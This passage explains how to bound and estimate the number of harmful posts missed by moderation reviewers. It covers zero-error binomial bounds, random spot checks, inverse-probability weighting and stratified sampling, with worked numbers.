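This result is weaker than it sounds. When a random sample of n items contains no errors, the binomial bound that Geifman and El-Yaniv use to set thresholds comes, at 95% confidence, to roughly:

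highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 / n

With n = 200, the limit is 1.5%, so up to about 1,490 harmful posts (about 1,475 by the exact bound) could remain among the 99,200. To lower the limit to 100 posts, the reviewers would have to check nearly 3,000 at random without finding a harmful one.

Random checks are also a poor way to find the harmful posts. If 100 of the unreviewed posts are harmful, a random sample of 200 has an 82% chance of containing none of them. The sample is mainly useful for showing whether there is a large problem. If there is, the harmful posts in the sample can guide a search for similar ones.

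Inverse-probability weighting combines the random checks with the others. Each reviewed item counts as many times as one divided by its probability of being chosen:

estimated total = sum over harmful items found of (1 / probability of review)

The 800 posts that the reviewers were certain to check each have a weight of 1. The 200 random posts each had a 200/99,200 probability of being chosen, so each has a weight of 496. If the reviewers find 430 harmful posts among the 800 and one among the 200, the estimate is 430 + 496 = 926 harmful posts in total. Counting only the harmful posts they found would give 431.

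The estimate is correct on average but very imprecise when it is based on only one harmful post. If a random sample of 200 posts contains one harmful post, the 95% interval for the number of harmful posts among the unreviewed ones runs from about 13 to 2,730.

The reviewers could also sample some posts with higher probability than others. For example, they could take 100 of their random checks from the 9,200 unreviewed posts with the highest scores, with a weight of 92 each, and the other 100 from the remaining 90,000, with a weight of 900 each. If most of the missed harmful posts have middling scores, the reviewers will find more of them and estimate the total more precisely. But the guarantee for the lowest-scoring posts becomes weaker. If the 100 checks there find nothing, as many as 2,700 harmful posts could remain among the 90,000.

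The same weights can correct the data used to fit an adjustment to the scores, so that a few randomly checked items represent the many that nobody reviewed. A single label with a weight of 900 can then dominate the fit, so users often cap the largest weights, which adds some bias but makes the results more stable.

Weighting works only if every item had some chance of review and the user recorded that chance. Greedy choice and the upper confidence bound give most items no chance. Softmax sampling gives every item a chance, but if an item's chance is one in a million, finding it adds a million to the estimate. A random share avoids this by setting a minimum probability, which is about 0.2% per post when reviewers check 200 of the 99,200.
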